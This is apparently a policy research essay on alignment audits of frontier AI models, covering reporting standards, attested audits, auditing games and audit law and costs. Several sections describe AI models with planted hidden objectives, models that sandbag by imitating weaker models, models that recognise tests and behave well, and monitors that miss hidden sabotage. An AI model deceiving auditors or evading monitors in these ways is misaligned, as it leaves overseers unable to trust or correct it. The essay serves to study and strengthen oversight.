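Some processors can provide that kind of evidence. They contain a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that encrypts its memory and keeps out even the computer's owner. The chip can sign a statement of exactly which software it loaded.

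Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to run an audit inside a secure hardware enclave. The developer loads the encrypted model and the auditor loads the encrypted tests, so neither has to show its secrets to the other. The hardware runs the tests and produces an overall result, with a signed statement that ties the result to the fingerprints of the model and the tests. The statement goes into a public log. A customer can later check that the model answering their questions is the one the auditor tested.

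In its November audit, AISI examined a somewhat different version of Opus 4.5 from the one Anthropic released. Recording a fingerprint for each version would prevent anyone from confusing the two, although an outsider still couldn't tell how much the difference mattered.

The prototype was far from ready for frontier models. Schnabl and colleagues tested it with a small model, a compressed 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, on 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. On the general knowledge test, the model scored 51.4%, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. The prototype generated fewer than two tokens a second, so a million tokens would take more than six days, compared with about 83 minutes on the graphics processor.

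Most of this cost came from using a general-purpose processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect that secure graphics processors could reduce the overhead to about five times the normal cost. In 2025, the technology could not split one model across several graphics processors, which the largest models require. Users also have to trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon.

The design suits tests with automatic scores better than alignment audits. It releases only one aggregate result, but in an alignment audit people need to read the transcripts. The hardware would have to release those too, perhaps encrypted for named readers. An audit like AISI's also uses an evaluator model and a judge model, which would have to run inside the protected area or communicate with it from outside. The signed statement proves that a particular test gave a particular result, but it doesn't show whether anyone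 ran other tests.

A less demanding use might be to protect only the judge. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes using secure hardware to run a model that scores grant applications, which is much like scoring transcripts. An outsider could verify that the approved model, scoring criteria and prompt were used, that the model scored the file the applicant submitted, and that nobody altered the score afterwards. In an audit, this would stop an auditor from secretly rewriting the judge's criteria after seeing the first flags. The hardware's limits would matter less because the judge can be a much smaller model than the one under test.

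## Reporting what was tested, dropped and not found

Policymakers, customers and most researchers see only the published report, not the audit file. The report can mislead them even if every statement in it is true, because the auditor may have dropped a test that was going badly, changed the plan halfway through, or left out tests that found nothing.

Reporting rules for alignment audits need to cover both positive and negative results, because a developer may be tempted to omit positive results and a researcher who hopes to demonstrate a danger may be tempted to omit negative ones.

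### Six reporting standards

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a detailed checklist for developers' model reports, after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The first version covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological capability. Developers using it should report which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, how many runs they did, and what happened under alternative test conditions. They should also state what evidence would overturn their conclusions and whether they registered this in advance.

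Two further checklist items would suit alignment audits particularly well. Developers should describe any notable disagreements about what the results mean, and state how much time they allowed for interpreting the results before release. But the checklist covers only the evaluations a developer chooses to report, so a developer could follow it closely and still leave out an entire test.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides a reporting template that concentrates on the circumstances of an audit. Three of its nine headings are general principles (justifications, assumptions and limitations). The other six cover who the auditors are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. The template distinguishes tests of capability from tests of tendency, so it can be used for alignment audits.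 It also covers when the findings will become obsolete, for example after substantial further training, which would be useful when a developer releases a later version than the one the auditor tested. None of the nine headings deals specifically with dropped tests, deviations or negative results.

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with a framework that follows an evaluation from design to publication and includes a registered plan, the changes evaluators made during the test, and differences between runs. An appendix raises the problem of unreported runs and "file-drawer" risks, meaning that unwelcome results may go unpublished.

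Commitments made before a test, pilot runs and changes made during the test rarely leave a published trace. Ghosh and colleagues left them out when they built a website that fills in the cards automatically from published material. They expect registries to hold this information instead. The EvalEval Coalition, which runs the site, treats an empty field as "a claim not made". This is fair to developers who never ran a particular test, but readers can't distinguish them from developers who ran it and disliked the result.

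The AI Evaluator Forum is an association of evaluation organisations whose founding members include METR, RAND and Transluce. It published the AEF-1 standard in 2025, and the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as requiring that evaluators have enough access, computing power and time, control their methods and the presentation of their results, and use transparent methods.

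SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped write AEF-1, explains how it applies the standard. Developers see its reports before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions and discloses which evaluations it ran. These rules protect readers mainly against omissions by the developer.

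Access conditions also affect reporting, because an evaluator that receives only the outputs can't know whether someone else left out a batch of runs. Adan and colleagues studied three joint testing exercises by government institutes and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute first annotated data and later designed tasks, but the published record doesn't show it running any models.

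OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 asks outside evaluators to report the claim they are testing, the harness, the budget (including retries), and how they checked for problems such as reward hacking. It also asks them to state how many samples were compromised by refusals, and how confirmed cases of cheating or other problems affected the scores. A report that met these requests would reveal many of its exclusions. But OpenAI limits the playbook to capabilities, safeguards and comparisons between models. A footnote leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment, or any claim about what a model tends to do.

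Canada's guidance is more general and has no item on dropped tests, deviations or negative results. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* covers tests of capability, alignment and safeguards. It says evaluators should disclose at least their purpose, method, model settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest. It is part of a series by members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's own best-practice document excludes tests of how a model tends to behave.

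The Canadian guidance asks evaluators to give a confidence interval with each score, so a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly would get a range of 74% to 89%. Doing the same would improve almost every report of a clean audit. An auditor who finds no sabotage in 100 independent runs should report a rate between 0% and about 3.6%, not "none".

| Standard | Dropped tests | Deviations | Negative results | Who has to follow it |
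| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audit Cards | No specific item | No specific item | No specific item | Nobody |
| STREAM | No item, but asks for the number of runs | Asks only whether developers registered the conditions that would overturn their conclusions | Asks which results would rule out a capability | Nobody |
| Evaluation Cards | Raised in an appendix | In the framework, but not on the website | Raised in an appendix | Nobody |
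| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | Evaluators list the tests they ran | Covered by a general duty to describe methods | Developers can't remove unfavourable findings | Organisations that adopt it |
| OpenAI's playbook | Asks about refusals and rescored runs | Asks about changes of harness | No specific item | Nobody, though OpenAI decides who gets early access to its models |
| Canadian guidance | No item | No item | No item | Nobody |

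None of the six clearly requires all three items, and none binds a developer.

Guidance on research methods already contains better-worded rules, any of which an alignment standard could adopt with little change. Lu and colleagues recommend their own practice of logging every amendment and keeping every negative result. They place registered studies that have passed an audit in the top tier of evidence and single-seed studies in the bottom tier. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) suggests that reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tried. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists selective reporting as a threat and gives the example of a team that runs three studies and publishes only the successful one.

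### What surveys of published reports found

Staufer and colleagues applied their template to 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside organisations. They scored each report under each heading, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account, and the average score was 0.86.

Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluators had tested (1.25). They scored lowest on access and resources (0.35) and on how the auditors were selected and paid (0.15). Seventeen of the 20 reports gave no information about either selection or payment. Google's four documents had average scores from 0.56 to 1.44, so practice was inconsistent even within one company.

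The scores measure how much a report discloses, not the quality of the work. A report that stated nobody had reviewed it, and explained why, could get full marks for review. The survey also can't show how often evaluators dropped tests or changed their plans, because the template has no heading for either.

Ghosh and colleagues examined far more results, but in less depth. Their website covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and almost 102,000 results, which are benchmark scores rather than findings from alignment audits. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. The median benchmark had documentation for only 10.7% of the fields they checked.

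The study also found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of cases. Similar discrepancies may go unnoticed in alignment audits, because a second organisation seldom repeats the first one's tests.

Even a developer's own figures can be hard to compare over time. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* reports that Anthropic switched between averaging 5 and 10 trials on a science benchmark, and that OpenAI first took the majority answer from 64 attempts on a mathematics benchmark, then from 8. Similar changes in an alignment audit could make a new model look better behaved than the last one when only the test had changed.

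Surveys of this kind can't find a test that the published report leaves out entirely. The *COMPare* team could count missing outcomes only because medical researchers had registered their plans, and nobody can make a similar count for alignment audits until auditors register theirs. The extra reporting can be short. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a survey of academic AI evaluations, has a protocol on a public registry and a short section listing the deviations from it.

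### An illustration from recent outside reports

A few outside reports from 2026 already contain some of the missing items. These are examples and don't show how common good reporting is.

AISI reported exclusions well in its October investigation of the Mythos 5 incident. It explained why it had left GPT-6 Astra out of one comparison and disclosed how many of Opus 4.8's runs had ended early. METR was similarly open about GPT-5.6 Sol, publishing estimates under three ways of handling cheating.

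METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report disclosed the company's veto, but the reviewers could not have known if Anthropic had left a test out of the report.

A report can also omit a whole company. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies had no right to approve publication, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements, but any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't tell whether another company joined, saw an embarrassing finding and left. METR disclosed this weakness itself. Publishing the number of companies that began the exercise would remove much of the doubt without naming any that withdrew.

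### What a clean audit is worth

Auditors who report negative results also have to help readers interpret them. How much a clean audit should reassure readers depends on how likely the problem was beforehand, how often the method catches it, and how often the method raises a false alarm.

Suppose 200 of every 1,000 models have a hidden problem, and the audit wrongly flags 5% of the 800 good ones. The other 760 good models will get a clean result. If the audit catches 75% of the bad models, 50 of them will get a clean result too, so 50 of the 810 clean results, about 6%, will belong to bad models. If the audit catches only 30%, 140 bad models will get a clean result, and the share will be 140 out of 900, or about 16%.

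In general, let *π* be the probability of the problem before the audit, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. After a clean result, the probability is

*π*(1 − *d*) / [*π*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *π*)(1 − *f*)].

With a starting probability of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, this gives:

| Detection rate | Probability of the problem after a clean audit | Probability after a flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
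| 5% | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 16% | 60% |
| 75% | 6% | 79% |
| 95% | 1% | 83% |

An audit that flags bad models no more often than good ones provides no information. An audit that detects 30% of bad models is fairly useful when it finds a problem but not very reassuring when it finds nothing.

Readers will disagree about the starting probability, and the auditor can't settle that for them. Someone who started at 50% would still put the probability of the problem at about 21% after a clean result from the audit with a 75% detection rate. The report should include the detection rate because readers need it to do this calculation.

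A published clean audit is weaker evidence when other audits go unreported. Suppose a developer commissions three independent audits, each with a detection rate of 75%, and publishes only one that came out clean. A bad model has a 58% chance of getting at least one clean result, while a good model is almost certain to get one. The published result then leaves a 13% chance that the model is bad, about twice what a reader unaware of the other two audits would estimate. If all three audits were clean, the chance would be below 1%.

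That last figure is optimistic because several audits may share a weakness. If a model recognises the scenarios and behaves well in all of them, a second audit with the same scenarios will provide almost no new evidence.

### Using planted problems to measure detection

Auditors can calculate how many runs they need to catch a rare behaviour, but not whether their scenarios would provoke it or whether they would recognise an unfamiliar problem. They need positive controls to test both. Researchers often obtain these through auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden problem and another tries to find it.

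Anthropic ran a game of this kind in 2025. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to produce whatever it believed the scoring systems used in training would reward, even when this made its answers worse. Four teams then investigated the model without being told what was wrong, and three found the hidden objective.

The three successful teams could examine the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth, like many outside auditors, could only send it questions. All four studied the same model. For both reasons, 75% is not a reliable general detection rate, and the game shows more about the value of access than about how many hidden problems auditors would find. If a report doesn't disclose the auditors' access, as most in the *Audit Cards* survey did not, readers can't tell whether the successful teams' result or the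 fourth team's is relevant.

The detection rate also depends on how much investigating auditors do. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same model to an AI agent that investigates other models. A single investigation found the cause 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many investigations raised the rate to 42%. With the starting probability and false-alarm rate used above, a clean result would leave the probability at about 19% after one investigation and about 13% after the combined method.

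In Anthropic's later test, the auditors caught all three saboteurs and cleared both harmless models used as controls, but these samples are very small. A method that catches only 37% of saboteurs would catch all three about 5% of the time, and a method that wrongly flags three-quarters of harmless models would clear both about 6% of the time. Reports should therefore give the number of controls along with the detection rate.

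Deliberate underperformance can be much harder to detect when a model conceals it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game run by AISI in which a red team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform on purpose. The team looking for these models couldn't reliably tell them from the honest ones. Some had learned to imitate a weaker model convincingly. Further training on a correct demonstration restored the underperforming models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models as well.

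An improvement after training was therefore weak evidence of sandbagging. Suppose a method flags 75% of bad models but also 40% of good ones. If a model initially has a 20% chance of being bad, a flag raises that probability only to about 32%, compared with 79% if the method flags just 5% of good models. Auditing games need enough harmless models to measure the false-alarm rate, and an auditor who reports only successful detections leaves out the false alarms needed to interpret them.

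### Why detection rates may not carry over

Researchers who plant a problem in a model usually choose a single behaviour and know exactly what counts as finding it. A problem that arises naturally might be a loose collection of habits that appear only on long tasks, with no hidden objective to discover. Auditors in an auditing game also know that some of the models have a problem, so they have good reason to keep looking, whereas in a real audit they might stop after a week of clean transcripts.

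Detection rates from games could be too low for crude problems and too high for subtle ones. The red team in the sandbagging game was trying to defeat the other side, whereas a naturally misaligned model might make no effort to hide. The rates are most useful for comparing methods on the same models, or for showing that a method misses an easy case.

Evaluation awareness is harder to allow for. Apollo Research (2026) describes it as a by-product of models' increasingly general ability to reason about their situation. If that's right, a detection rate measured on an older model may not hold for a newer one. Suppose a method catches 75% of bad models when they don't recognise the test, but half of the bad models do recognise it and behave perfectly. The overall detection rate falls by almost half, and the probability that a model is bad after a clean audit is about 14% instead of 6%.

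A model known to have misbehaved outside the laboratory, or in a test that went wrong, can serve as a more natural control. Mythos 5 became one after July. It often attacked outsiders in AISI's simulated scenarios, which shows that the scenarios could provoke this behaviour in at least one model that nobody had trained to show it for a game. The finding that Opus 5.5 made no such attacks in the same scenarios is therefore more informative than the same finding from an untried test.

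Zero cases in 300 independent runs would only be evidence against a rate above about 1%, and these runs weren't fully independent because they shared 100 scenarios. Opus 5.5 may also have recognised that it was being tested. AISI designed the scenarios around the July incident, so their success with Mythos 5 doesn't show that they would detect a different kind of misconduct.

A useful report of a negative result would include these qualifications. For the sabotage audit in the example plan, it might read:

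> We found no confirmed sabotage in 598 attempted tasks. We started 641 runs and replaced 31 refusals and 12 crashes. The judge model flagged nine runs, and both readers cleared all nine. In a separate check, the judge model flagged 16 of 20 transcripts that contained known sabotage. At that detection rate, our result is evidence against a sabotage rate above about 0.6%, but does not support the 0.5% limit we had planned to claim. After run 212 we repaired a tool that had been returning empty files, and all nine flags came after the repair. We abandoned no other audit of this model.

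The paragraph shows in about a hundred words that the claim should be narrower than planned. The note about the tool would also lead a careful reader to ask whether the first 212 runs gave the model much opportunity for sabotage. An auditor who reported only "no sabotage in 598 tasks" would be truthful but would omit both points.

### A registry and a journal for null results

Some negative results never appear in any report. A researcher may try a new way of detecting deception, find that it doesn't work and move on, and another researcher may waste a month on the same idea. Negative results, which researchers often call *null results*, include failures of a method as well as tests in which a model behaved well.

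*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a blog post, considers combining a registry of research protocols with a journal that accepts negative results. Ideally, the journal would guarantee publication to anyone who registered a sound protocol, much like a registered report. Researchers could see what others had already tried. AI systems doing research might also combine the results of thousands of small experiments that no person would have time to read.

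The post gives more space to the difficulties, and its author ends up doubtful. If an incompetent team reports that a method failed, other researchers learn almost nothing about the method, so somebody has to review the submissions. The people best qualified to do that may have more valuable work. Writing up a failure takes time and earns little prestige. Much safety research is private, so the registry would be incomplete. Researchers might also follow up one another's entries instead of developing their own ideas, which would make their work less varied.

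The author prefers two cheaper measures. Respected researchers could publicly encourage people to publish negative results, and funders could offer small grants for writing them up.

These objections are stronger against a journal for the whole field than against a registry of audits. Few organisations audit unreleased frontier models, and developers know which ones they have given access to, so a registry could be fairly complete. Positive controls also partly address the worry about competence. If an auditor reports that a method caught 16 of 20 known cases, a reader who doesn't know the auditor's reputation still has some reason to take it seriously when the method finds nothing.

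AI agents are also making it easier to write up results, but someone would still have to check the entries, given the false registration claim in the studies that Dong directed. If results are easier to write up, the number of poor submissions could rise and make the shortage of reviewers worse.

Researchers can use an existing registry, such as the Open Science Framework, which serves many fields and holds the protocol for *Frontier Lag*. AI safety researchers mainly lack a reason to register. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* proposes that conferences and journals ask authors whether they registered their study and, if not, why. They could also create a separate category for registered work. These measures would reach academic researchers, but not a developer that publishes its audit in its own system card.

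### When to withhold a null result

There are good reasons to keep some null results private, especially those that show a detection method failing. Suppose researchers train a model to hide sabotage and find that a widely used monitor misses it every time. Other auditors need to know this, but a full description would also help anyone who wanted to build such a model, and later models might learn the technique from their training data. Reporting that a model behaved well in 598 ordinary tasks carries much less risk.

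A registry can create risks even when it leaves dangerous studies out. *Quick thoughts* notes that a clear map of the field could have obvious gaps where the hazardous work should be, and a newcomer could find dangerous ideas by looking at those gaps. The author suspects that this argument is too broad, because it would count against any clear overview of research. The more practical problem is that if researchers register a study and then refuse to publish the result, their silence may suggest that they found something dangerous.

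Yet a general permission to withhold results would give developers an excuse to hide embarrassing ones. Brundage and colleagues complain that public information rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld unfavourable findings. The rules therefore have to limit who can withhold a result and specify what they must still disclose.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and include that party's statement in the public report. Under the Canadian guidance, the public should get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls, and developers may need the details of a weakness to fix it. Brundage and colleagues want boards, executives and some regulators to receive the full audit report when outsiders see only a summary or a redacted version.

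In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) compare four levels of public disclosure for evaluators who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary and a detailed report. Alignment is one of the three areas they want these evaluators to examine. They recommend a detailed report at least every quarter, including the main uncertainties and any recommendations the developer has not yet addressed.

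Under their proposal, the developer would have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether the redactions mattered to their conclusions. These terms are much stronger than those of METR's October review. However, a developer that can end an ongoing arrangement may still influence what evaluators choose to publish.

The public version of a report on a failed detection method could be short. An auditor might disclose that a named method caught one of four models trained to hide sabotage, and that an outside body had read the full results. Readers would then know not to be reassured when that method finds nothing, without learning how the other three models evaded detection.

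## What the law already requires and what more would cost developers

No law in force requires a frontier developer to register an audit plan before testing or to list the tests it abandoned. European Union law comes closest to requiring both. In the United States, California has rules in force, and the laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois's framework and audit requirements do not apply until 2028. These state laws mostly cover what a company publishes and require little of the records behind it. Developers already do some of the work that stricter rules would demand, so the cost of those rules depends on how much they already do.

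### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could pose "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice gives them one way to comply, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the code's rules on testing. The experts who led the drafting assumed these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

The code covers alignment audits as well as capability tests. Signatories must assess what their models tend to do, and one of the four risks all of them must examine is loss of control, which includes deception and resistance to having goals changed.

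They must keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and show it on request to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for such models. By release, they normally also send the AI Office a report with all results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, a description of how they ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples, while the public gets at most a summary.

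Five samples show a regulator what a test looked like, but they will rarely reveal uncommon misbehaviour. In the example audit of 598 tasks, the judge model flagged nine transcripts, and five transcripts chosen at random would miss all nine about 93% of the time. Developers must also hand over any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk, but they decide which transcripts qualify.

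The code does require a kind of decision rule. Each signatory must write a framework with criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, give the AI Office an unredacted copy, and release a model only if the model meets them. A company that has already done this for one model will usually have criteria on file before it tests the next, and it must date and explain any changes to them.

These criteria are still much looser than a registered plan. For the main risks, they must refer to a model's capabilities, but references to its tendencies are optional, so a developer could comply without stating how much sabotage would be unacceptable. A developer can also revise the criteria after seeing its results, as long as it records the change and can justify the new version.

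The duty covers all relevant results, but it is unclear whether that includes discarded tests. If an auditor drops a scenario after three runs, the developer may not consider anything it produced a result. Companies may also wait until the AI Office asks before compiling the record of their key decisions. By then, the people who dropped a test may have forgotten why, or may have an incentive to give a different reason.

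### Three American states

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies its main duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments and the results. They may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the unredacted information for five years. They must also regularly send the state's emergency office confidential summaries of any assessments of risks from using their models internally.

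The five-year rule covers only information that a developer redacts from a published document. It doesn't cover the transcripts behind a summary or tests that the document never mentions.

SB 53's thresholds concern capabilities, but its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, so some alignment audits fall within the law. Under the incident rules, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but not if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour. The exemption is reasonable because a test that provokes deception is working as intended, but it means that a developer's most alarming audit result may not count as an incident.

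New York briefly had a stronger rule on test records. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it in December 2025, would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for a third party to replicate the procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. But the law firm A&O Shearman noted at the time that lawmakers had reportedly agreed to changes the governor wanted. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

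The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) closely follows California's law, including the five-year rule for redacted information. It removed the duty to keep replicable test records before that duty took effect. The act lets the state office in charge add reporting requirements, so New York could restore something similar without passing another law.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the act's main duties and describes any material deviations from the law, not deviations from a test plan.

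The Illinois act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but it lets developers restrict how auditors take notes, copy documents or remove materials. An auditor who can't take notes can't keep the kind of file that financial auditing standards require. The auditor could instead leave a complete file on the developer's premises, provided the developer couldn't alter it.

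| Rule | Records to keep | For how long | Who sees what | Plan before testing | Discarded tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU code | Descriptions and results of evaluations | 10 years after release | AI Office, on request; the public may get a summary | Criteria for acceptable risk, but no test plan | Only if the results are relevant to a systemic risk |
| California | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years | The public sees redacted documents; the state gets some confidential summaries | No | No |
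| New York | As in California | 5 years | As in California | No | No, but the state office could add a rule |
| Illinois | As in California, plus the full audit report | 5 years; the audit report for as long as a model is deployed, plus 5 years | The auditor sees what the audit reasonably needs; the state and public get a redacted report | No | No |

Developers could make a plan binding without new legislation. All three state laws require large developers to follow their own published frameworks, and New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer whose framework promised to register every alignment audit would therefore break the law if it failed to do so. That liability also gives cautious company lawyers a good reason to keep such promises out of the framework.

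### Proposals in Washington

Three federal bills were under discussion in early December 2026, and none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
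- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, in Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The version introduced in July included independent audits, with duties that depended on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

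Each bill could affect record-keeping in a different way. A regulator that approves releases could refuse to consider a model until it had seen a dated plan and a list of abandoned tests. Evaluators working inside the company might see a test being abandoned and ask about it that day. Independent auditors would depend more on the written record, because they arrive after the company has made most of the decisions.

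Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Developers will therefore soon be paying for outside audits whether or not Congress acts.

### The price of an outside audit

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, meaning how confident an auditor can be in the conclusions. They offer loose cost estimates for each, "with very high uncertainty":

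| Assurance | What the auditor does | What the audit can catch | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limited | Tests one system for a few weeks or months, relying heavily on the company's statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the paperwork | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| Moderate | Spends months reading internal documents, interviewing staff and repeating some of the company's tests | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked results | About $1 million or more |
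| High | Works with the company for years and may examine anything | Most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
| Very high | Checks continuously, on the assumption that the company may be cheating | Even fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

They consider high assurance very difficult at present and very high assurance infeasible. The audits they have in mind also cover misuse, security and management, so the figures are only a rough guide to the cost of an alignment audit.

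The difference between limited and moderate assurance, the first two levels, matters most for record-keeping. An auditor providing limited assurance would mostly have to take the company's word that it had reported its tests fairly. Moderate assurance is the first level at which the auditor could expect to notice cherry-picking. A complete record of runs should make moderate assurance cheaper, because the auditor wouldn't have to reconstruct the history from interviews and old messages.

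Frequent releases raise the cost because a limited audit covers one system and its conclusions soon go out of date. A developer that released six models a year and bought a limited audit of each would spend $1.8 million to $3.6 million, roughly what Brundage and colleagues expect a year of much deeper oversight to cost.

The developer would normally pay for an audit, and New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws. For high assurance, Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay.

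### What planning and records would add

None of these prices separates the cost of planning and documentation from the cost of testing. The following estimate is purely illustrative. It assumes a four-person team that tests for 20 working days, at a cost of $2,000 per person per day:

| Task | Person-days | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write the plan and have colleagues review it | 8 | $16,000 |
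| Record changes, exclusions and reasons (half an hour per person each day) | 5 | $10,000 |
| Have a second person read the flagged transcripts | 2 | $4,000 |
| List deviations and dropped tests, and check the log against the developer's count | 3 | $6,000 |
| Complete and seal the file | 2 | $4,000 |
| Have an outsider review the file | 5 | $10,000 |
| Total | 25 | $50,000 |

That is about 11% of a $450,000 audit, the midpoint of the range for limited assurance. If every task took twice as long, the share would be 22%. The additional cost would be smaller for organisations that already do some of this work, such as AISI.

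Storage would cost almost nothing. The 6,400 AISI transcripts mentioned earlier, at 30 pages each and 3,000 characters per page, would take up about 0.6 gigabytes. Even a thousand times as much text would cost less than $200 a year to store at a typical cloud price of about two cents per gigabyte per month. Keeping the records secure for ten years would cost much more than the disk space.

The cost of extra runs depends on the length of the task. Moving from the 598-run rule to the 947-run rule, which allows a good model one bad run, adds 349 runs. At $10 a run, these would cost about $3,500. If each run were a long software project that cost $200, they would cost about $70,000, more than everything in the table. If the developer gives the outside auditor free computing power, the developer bears that cost instead.

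A positive control, which is a version of the model trained to have a hidden problem, could also cost more than the paperwork. If two engineers needed 20 working days to train one, their time alone would cost $80,000. The developer would usually do this work because it has the model's weights and the equipment to train it. But several auditors could use the same control model, so the developer wouldn't have to pay for a new one each time.

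### Experience with pre-registration and Sarbanes-Oxley

In a survey of 355 researchers published by Alexandra Sarafoglou and colleagues in 2022, most of the 299 who had pre-registered a study thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, while most of the others expected the opposite. The main complaints were more stress and longer projects. The results may overstate support for pre-registration, because people who dislike it are less likely to try it or to answer a survey about it. The respondents were also academics, whose delays don't hold up a product.

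The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB, also required listed companies to assess and document their own financial controls, and required many of them to pay an outside auditor to check that work. The SEC initially expected the internal work to cost an average of about $91,000 a year per company. A 2005 survey of 217 companies by Financial Executives International, an association of finance managers, found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million. These were large companies and the total included auditors' fees, which the SEC's figure did not, so the two aren't directly comparable. Even so, the gap is a good reason to distrust an estimate of $50,000.

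The burden was heaviest for small companies. A 2006 study by the US Government Accountability Office found that the smallest listed companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue in 2004, compared with $0.13 for the largest. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted most small companies from the outside audit of their controls.

AI laws already make allowances for smaller companies. The main duties in California, New York and Illinois begin at $500 million in revenue, so a $1 million audit would cost a covered company at most 0.2% of its revenue. The European code lets smaller companies simplify some of their reporting.

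Auditors may need more help than developers. A large developer can hire someone to keep records, but a ten-person testing organisation would have to take a researcher off the tests. If detailed rules drove small auditors out of the market, developers would have fewer to choose from, and the remaining firms could charge more. A common template, free logging software and a grace period would each reduce this problem. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers in Illinois might hold a trial audit before the first compulsory one.

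### Delay

For a large developer, a late release could cost far more than an audit. A company just at the states' $500 million revenue threshold would postpone about $960,000 in sales, roughly the price of a moderate audit, for each week it delayed a model that would raise its revenue by 10%. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the figure would be $96 million. Some customers would buy later, but others would go to a competitor.

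Testing periods are already short. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI then had eight days with Opus 4.5, and its pre-release tests generally take one to several weeks. The European code, by contrast, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, including time to design the tests and analyse the results.

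Twenty business days is a long time at the current pace of releases. AISI was testing Mythos 5 in late July 2026, and by September Anthropic was preparing to release Mythos 5.1. If a developer releases a model every two months, testing for that long would take up almost half the time between releases. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that longer evaluations take up the developer's staff time and can disrupt its release schedule. Their paper is about tests of dangerous capabilities, but an alignment audit of the same length would cause the same scheduling problem.

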